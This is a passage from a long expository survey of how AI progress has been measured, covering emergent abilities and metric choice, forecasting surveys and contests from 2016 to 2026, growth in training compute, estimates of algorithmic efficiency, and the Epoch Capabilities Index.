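Schaeffer and colleagues checked both predictions on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, scores improved gradually as models got larger. When they used many more questions, the smaller models scored above zero. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on the BIG-bench collection appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. They also produced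 "emergent" abilities in small image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement. Jason Wei's main reply to the 2023 paper was that for many tasks the strict score is the one people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The reader who commented on *Thoughts on short timelines* had similarly argued that a straight line on a chart may conceal a sudden gain in usefulness, because a system that almost works is much less useful than one that works.

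Another reply is that some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss in predicting text instead of by their size. On several benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then began to rise. This also happened with scores that give partial credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer.

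The choice of metric therefore explains much of the sudden jump on tasks with long exact answers, such as arithmetic, but it does not fully explain the jumps on other tasks. The smoother curve is not necessarily the correct one, since counting wrong tokens is also a choice of unit.

A smooth measure is useful in practice if it allows a forecast. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's results on part of the HumanEval programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which can show steady improvement while the success rate is still low. The method works only if the smaller models succeed at least occasionally, so it is little help with a task on which all of them are still guessing.

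## 2016 to 2026: Forecasts as a measure of surprise

Another way to judge progress is to compare it with dated predictions. These don't depend on hindsight, and they let us compare fields as different as Go and laundry by how many years early or late each milestone came. Since 2016, AI has reached many benchmark scores and mathematical milestones sooner than forecasters expected, while some products arrived later than their makers promised. Neither pattern alone shows whether the pace was rising, because even steady progress will surprise a forecaster who always expects too little.

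### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and four colleagues surveyed people who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted replied (21%). The questions covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and at least 24 people considered each one.

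Some respondents gave the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. Others gave the chance that AI would reach it within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and reported the year at which the average reached 50%. If such forecasts are well calibrated, AI should reach about half of the milestones before their forecast years.

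The 42 people who considered the survey's Go question estimated when AI would defeat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". They put this 17.6 years away, around the start of 2034. The question's text included estimates that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee in March, two months before the survey opened, though people often misquote the question as a forecast of what AlphaGo did. AlphaGo Zero didn't meet the question's condition in 2017, since its 4.9 million games were about a hundred times Lee's estimated total.

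AI was forecast to outscore professional testers on all Atari games in 8.8 years, or by early 2025. Agent57 did so early, in 2020, on the standard set of 57 games.

The survey also asked whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of respondents' careers. According to the paper's text, 67% said the second half and 10% said the first. A table in the same paper gives 65% and 11%, with 24% seeing no difference. The median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing 2013 to 2016 with the three years before. AlexNet appeared late in that earlier period.

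This is weaker evidence than the size of the majority suggests. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as progress, and a growing field produces more papers to notice even if each one matters less. People also tend to leave areas that have stalled, so a survey of current authors probably misses some who saw a slowdown.

### How later surveys moved

Survey respondents also forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2016 respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports 2060 as the equivalent date from a similar survey in late 2019, although forecasts for several nearer milestones had moved earlier. Respondents to a 2022 repeat also gave 2060.

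If progress matches expectations, the expected date stays the same. By this measure, progress in the years that produced the transformer, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 did not greatly surprise researchers as a group. The date then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

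Answers about particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 repeated milestones, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by early 2022, but this had not yet happened. The larger change in the overall date may therefore reflect a change in mood about AI more than new estimates of what it could do. Respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, and most again reported faster progress in the second half of that time.

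The wording of the question affected forecasts as much as the year of the survey did. In 2023, people asked for the year when machine intelligence would reach a given probability put it 17 years away, while people asked for its probability by a given year put it 34 years away. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2116, almost 70 years later, though the two events are nearly the same. The shift toward earlier dates since 2022 still looks real, because Grace and colleagues used both wordings each time, and even the longer 2023 estimate of 34 years was below the combined 2022 estimate of 37.

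*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of predicting that general AI is 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 answer of 24 years falls within that range, but the 2016 answer was 45 years.

### The MATH forecast

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, started a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

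| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (photographs altered to fool the network) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given the first two results almost no chance but had considered the other two plausible. They had expected a score just over 50% on MATH by 2025, so that score came three years early. Steinhardt had thought even their forecasts were too optimistic.

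Hypermind limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, but this explains little of the error on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who complained about the limit, thought 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group that had no such limit, to predict the 2026 score. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%, even with four more years.

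The deadline mattered far more. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. The best published score until then was 6.9%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high, and the contest would have recorded slower progress than expected on MATH.

### Superforecasters and experts

A larger tournament in 2022 collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in a relevant subject and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened in AI:

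| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants overestimated progress in carbon capture, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

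The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a stated success rate. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon on software tasks to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

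### The forecasts for 2025

Other forecasters had done better the year before. The website AI Digest collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports these medians:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
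| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

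The forecasters were close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Revenue was almost double their forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected.

FrontierMath shows how much surprise depends on the forecaster. The score of about 40% at the end of 2025 was almost exactly what this group had predicted. But in August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, predicted only 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

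### Cotra's and Todd's reviews

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 contest, also underestimated progress in 2026. In January she predicted that by December the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours, meaning that it would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person that long. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised her forecast in case progress had recently sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called the forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. She now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

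Because 12 hours is still less than 24, Cotra was revising a forecast in March rather than scoring one. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Her firmer evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

In August, Cotra reviewed ten other predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had given AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by December and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones, so she expected it to do about five in total. By mid-August, AI had clearly done two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the year's Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it had probably done two more, proving results worthy of a top mathematics journal and making a simple visual novel. Organising a wedding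 was still far off. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded in October that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts less so, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Of his own formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too low. He had expected models to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but they reached 94% by September 2026. He had also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

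The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected this in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by then, and Todd thinks his own revenue forecast may have been too high.

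### Surprise without acceleration

Suppose a forecaster always expects a benchmark score to rise by 5 points in the coming year. The table shows three fields whose scores start at 20 and reach 64 four years later, and how far each result beats the forecast.

| Year | Steady | Surprise | Speeding up | Surprise | Slowing down | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | | 20 | | 20 | |
| 1 | 31 | 6 | 28 | 3 | 34 | 9 |
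| 2 | 42 | 6 | 38 | 5 | 46 | 7 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 50 | 7 | 56 | 5 |
| 4 | 64 | 6 | 64 | 9 | 64 | 3 |

The forecaster's predictions are too low every year in all three fields, even the one that is slowing down. The fields can be told apart only by how the size of the surprise changes, and only if the forecaster keeps using the same rule. Real forecasters change their methods, and a different group answers each survey.

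Todd's explanation of his errors fits the steady case fairly well. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low even without further acceleration, though he also thinks he gave that possibility too little weight. He had also thought in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% was more like one from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles each year from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, someone who adds last year's gain will predict 6 instead of 8 and then 12 instead of 16, so the error grows even though the rate of growth is constant.

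Surprise is better evidence of acceleration when the forecaster has extended the recent trend in suitable units. Such a forecaster would correctly predict a gain of 11 in the steady field, but would be 2 points too low every year in the field that is speeding up. Cotra's January forecast was close to this kind. But a forecast like this adds little, since one could compare the results with the trend directly.

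### Which forecasts count

The choice of questions also affects how surprising progress looks. Forecasting contests need outcomes that a judge can settle, which favours benchmarks and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best on problems with checkable answers, so the contests over-represent the tasks on which AI has improved fastest. Cotra notes that her milestones had this bias. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than expected only on the one benchmark that tested resistance to deliberate deception.

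Judging long-range forecasts before their dates arrive introduces another bias, because a date that is too late can be proven wrong decades before one that is too early. The 2050 date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem already looked far too late in 2026. The 2016 survey's date of 2053 for AI surgeons may be far too early, but nobody can be sure before then. Even if errors were equally common in both directions, most of those visible today would be underestimates of progress. The 2025 contest avoided this bias because all its questions had the same deadline, and its errors went in both directions.

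Collections of bold public predictions give nearly the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" ones, had settled five by September 2026. Four had proved too early, including Hinton's forecast about radiologists and a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Like a set of benchmarks, five headline-making claims are not a fair sample. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research, is a more careful forecast. Although progress was faster than most forecasters expected, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

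Self-driving cars are the best-known case of forecasts that set the date too early. In August 2016, Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars, without steering wheels or pedals, in commercial ride services in 2021. It missed that date, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing the technology. In October 2016, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen either. But in 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. A forecast of a driverless taxi somewhere by 2021 would therefore have been right, even though driverless cars that anyone could buy and use anywhere were still years away.

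## 2018 to 2026: Separating computing power from better methods

A benchmark score can rise because researchers have found a better method or because they have run an old one on more chips. From 2018 onwards, several groups tried to separate the two causes. Growth in training compute was fairly easy to measure, but the contribution of better methods is much less certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year, and part of this gain may depend on having more compute.

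### The growth of training compute

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero. Where they could, they counted the operations in the network. Otherwise they assumed that the chips had run at about a third of their peak speed and multiplied that by the training time. For AlexNet, the two methods gave almost the same figure.

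Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual reading of Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. Most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once, and from companies paying for them. Amodei and Hernandez deliberately chose results that used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes only the best-funded projects, as AI Impacts objected in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*.

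Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected a much larger sample of 123 milestone systems and divided them into three groups:

| Period | Systems in the estimate | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17 to 29 |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, very large systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

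Training compute is a count of operations, which is a ratio scale, so the change in its growth around 2010 is a real acceleration. But compute is an input to research, and the results need not have accelerated to match.

The later figures depend heavily on how one treats two Go programs. AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much training compute as any earlier system in the sample, and AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as AlphaGo Master. The trend looks very steep if it ends with these programs in 2017 and almost flat if it starts with them. Over nearly the same years as OpenAI's study, the larger sample also gives a short doubling time, 3.7 months. The researcher Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, noting that GPT-3, the largest system of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

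Sevilla and colleagues avoided both conclusions by giving the very large systems a separate trend. The computing power used to train the ordinary systems then doubled every 4.5 months up to the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards, so the stall disappears. However, they picked out the large systems by intuition, then found a statistical threshold that fitted their choice, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

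The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is still growing about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. That is close to the rate for ordinary systems since 2010, so training compute has grown very fast for 15 years with little sign of speeding up.

### When a bigger budget looks like faster discovery

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) divides the growth in compute into two parts. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, and investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. The product of these rates is 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth the paper reports for the largest training runs.

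Suppose that better methods also make each operation three times as useful every year, and that a benchmark score rises by 10 points whenever compute adjusted for this gain, which researchers call effective compute, grows tenfold. A company with a fixed budget gets 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times as much effective compute each year, so its score rises by 6.5 points a year. If it starts increasing its budget 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 11-fold and the score rises by 10.5 points a year. Progress is 60% faster, although researchers are discovering better methods at the same rate as before. When the budget stops growing, the pace falls back to 6.5 points a year.

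Budgets were still growing in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This spending was growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's was growing threefold.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

One way to compare methods fairly is to measure how much compute each needs to reach the same result. The fall in that amount over time is algorithmic progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured it by training later networks on ImageNet until they matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. The table shows how many times less compute each network needed than AlexNet.

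| Network | Passes through the images | Operations per pass | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 4 passes through the images, compared with AlexNet's 90, and each pass took half as many operations. Altogether it used 44 times less compute, which Hernandez and Brown express as a halving every 16 months. The number of passes can fall even when the operations per pass rise. GoogLeNet needed far fewer passes than AlexNet, though each took more than twice as many operations.

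The figure of 44 is sensitive to how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps often changed the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four.

Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think their method underestimates progress, because it measures gains only after some system has reached the chosen level of performance. It therefore leaves out the advance made by AlexNet itself, although matching AlexNet with the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They also found faster gains in other areas, such as translation, where a transformer matched the recurrent network of 2014 three years later with 61 times less compute.

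Combining their estimate with OpenAI's, they calculated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold increase in computing power and a 25-fold gain from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about 80% of the growth.

### Estimates from many models

Retraining old networks is slow, and the result depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a formula to the published ImageNet results of many networks. It predicts accuracy from the training compute, the number of images and the year of publication. In their fit, the logarithm of effective compute rises by 0.159 for each later year and by 0.154 for each unit increase in the logarithm of real compute. Publication a year later therefore has the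 same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. Their final estimate, which averages over many resampled versions of the data, is slightly slower, with the compute needed for a given accuracy halving every nine months (95% confidence interval: 4 to 25 months).

They also divided the credit between methods, compute and data, which is difficult because the factors interact. For example, a new method alone might raise accuracy from 60% to 70%, more compute alone might raise it to 65%, and both together might raise it to 80%. The method then adds 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second. The usual solution, the Shapley value, averages over all possible orders, which credits the method with 12.5 points and compute with 7.5. By this calculation, better methods explain 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to a 50-layer residual network, but only 34% of the improvement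 from there to a large vision transformer.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a similar approach to text. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting the next token, and adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each training token counted for more in later years. If a parameter became twice as useful every 24 months and a token every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because the two rates add (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8). Their main estimate of the doubling time is 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

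Extended from 2014 to 2023, this rate implies that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold, so it contributed more than better methods did. Nobody has observed a gain from methods anywhere near 22,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues warn that the figure doesn't mean a tiny modern model could match a huge old one.

Neither study found good evidence of acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu say they assumed a constant rate because they had too little data to detect a change. Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a year, and tested each year from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was faster after the change in every case, but only a change in 2017 made much difference, and their sample was too small to rule out a modest speed-up.

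### A network from 1989 with the methods of 2022

Statistical estimates like these don't identify the better methods. Karpathy (2022) tried some on the network that LeCun's group had trained to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. The network has only 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images. The original images are apparently lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. The table shows the errors on 2,007 test digits, and the changes in its first five rows are cumulative.

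| Version | Errors |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 87 |
| Newer form of gradient descent | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 32 |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 training images | 54 |
| All the modern methods, 50,000 training images | 24 |

Methods developed over three decades removed about 60% of the errors without any new data. The improved network needed 80 passes through the images instead of 23, but training the old version for longer did not help much. The hardware had improved far more. Training the old version took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

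Some newer methods didn't help a network this small. A vision transformer shrunk to the size of the 1989 network did worse than the convolutional one. Karpathy also notes that residual connections and batch normalisation matter only in much larger networks, so these well-known advances of the 2010s would have been of little use on a 1989 computer.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the same was true of language models. They undid a small modern transformer's improvements one at a time, replacing the activation function, position encoding, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and form of gradient descent with older versions. Most of the changes had reduced compute by less than half. The modern design was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains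 together would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokens and other changes brought the total to about 76, almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to about 29 million, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a poor level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. The advantage from smaller improvements to the transformer since 2017 did not grow with scale.

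As a simplified example, suppose two methods perform equally well with compute C₀, but the new method's loss falls faster as compute increases, so that with compute C it performs as well as the old method does with compute C₀ × (C/C₀)^1.5.

| Compute with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ | C₀ | none |
| 100 C₀ | 1,000 C₀ | 10-fold |
| 10,000 C₀ | 1,000,000 C₀ | 100-fold |
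| 1,000,000 C₀ | 1,000,000,000 C₀ | 1,000-fold |

A company that switched to the new method once and then used ten times as much compute each year would measure 3.2-fold algorithmic progress every year if it compared its models with the old method, but none if it compared each model with its previous one. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that recent mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token, gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs and nothing relative to ordinary transformers.

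Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, better methods could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data 3.7, and everything else 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total. The apparently smooth yearly improvement may therefore come mostly from two discoveries whose value rose because companies bought more chips.

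The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so small errors in the slopes have large effects on the multipliers. The two main changes still accounted for most of the estimated gain when the difference between the slopes was raised or lowered by a quarter. A harder problem is that hardly anyone has tuned large LSTMs, and a well-tuned one might narrow the gap. The experiments also didn't test different training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and attribute most of the improvement in pretraining to better data. However, they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

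*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that gains have depended on scale and expresses an extreme version of this dependence as C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A the quality of the methods and T the training compute. With T = 10, raising A from 8 to 10 lifts capability from 80 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also rises. The paper also offers another explanation for the dependence on scale, which is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to grow. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have found methods that work well at small scale.

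### Newer and faster estimates

Most of the figures so far measure how well a network classifies images or predicts text, and they stop in 2023 or earlier. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a single capability scale that combines many benchmarks. To estimate how much capability a model gains from compute alone, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation differ in size but share the same methods and data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Leading models also gained 0.297 a year beyond what their compute explained, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

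The estimate depends greatly on which Llama generation is used for the first number. The compute needed falls fivefold a year using the original Llama, fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty is 1-fold to 50-fold. The calculation also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimates of algorithmic progress, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It tracks the models that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model.

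| Estimate | What had to stay the same | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7-fold | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction of text | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction of text | 2.1-fold | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
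| MIRI | A level that other models had already reached | | 16 to 60 |

The newer estimates count improvements that the older ones left out, so the rise in the second-to-last column, from under twofold to sixfold or more, does not necessarily show an acceleration. Benchmark scores reflect gains from training after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length before answering. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a later model can learn from the outputs of a stronger one. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues left out models trained in this way, since their own training compute understates what went into them.

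*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. One is the 2024 figure for pretraining compute, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, and one comes from the falling price of running open models. The compute needed to train a model and the price of running it are different quantities, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

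For the leading models, compute still seems to have mattered most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold growth in training compute, while improvements that all developers shared contributed a factor of only 7.5. But it also finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Private know-how of this kind is hard to detect by studying published methods.

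### More people for each advance

Even a well-measured rate of algorithmic progress doesn't show how productive researchers were, because their number also grew. Hernandez and Brown quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who describe the rate of progress as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Chip density kept doubling every two years, but by 2017 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each was, by this measure, less productive by the same factor. Bloom and colleagues concluded that ideas are getting harder to find.

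AI may follow the same pattern. Investment in AI through start-ups, public offerings and takeovers rose about fivefold between 2012 and 2018, yet the compute needed to match AlexNet fell at a fairly regular rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT's release, while research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 23% a year. If methods improved at a constant rate over that time, output per person fell by 58% a year using the laboratory figure and 19% using the sector-wide figure. It is not clear exactly whom to count, because many of the people the laboratories hired work on products and sales.

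The conclusion also depends on the choice of unit. Bloom's calculation treats every doubling as the same amount of output, so halving a billion-dollar training cost counts the same as halving the cost of training AlexNet, even though it saves far more money.

The argument gives a reason not to extend the trend without asking what sustained it. If each further halving takes more people and experiments, a steady pace requires growing effort, and it would slow if hiring and budgets merely levelled off. Scale-dependent methods add a second reason, since their gains grow with compute, and a company that stops buying more compute also stops getting larger gains from the methods it already has.

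## 2025 to 2026: Single scales of capability and the question of acceleration

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, too soon to show whether the pace of progress has changed. In 2025 researchers began using scales that combine easy and hard tests and can therefore track progress for longer. On the two best-known scales, progress sped up in 2024, but critics point out that the tests changed at about the same time. By late 2026 the debate had shifted to the pace of progress within individual companies. An outside evaluator estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

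### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. It uses the method of the 2025 study in which Ho and colleagues also estimated algorithmic progress. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the sigmoid, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A high slope means that the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, so a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

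In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula gives σ(1.60) = 83% for GPT-4 and σ(2.65) = 93% for GPT-5. On an invented harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it gives σ(4 × (1.60 − 2.5)) = 3% and σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.5)) = 65%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on the first benchmark and 62 on the second.

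The same formula also gives a model's capability, C, from its score. If a new model scores 80% on the harder benchmark, then 4 × (C − 2.5) must equal ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so C is 2.85. Researchers can compare this model with one that was tested only on the easier benchmark, as long as enough other models were tested on both.

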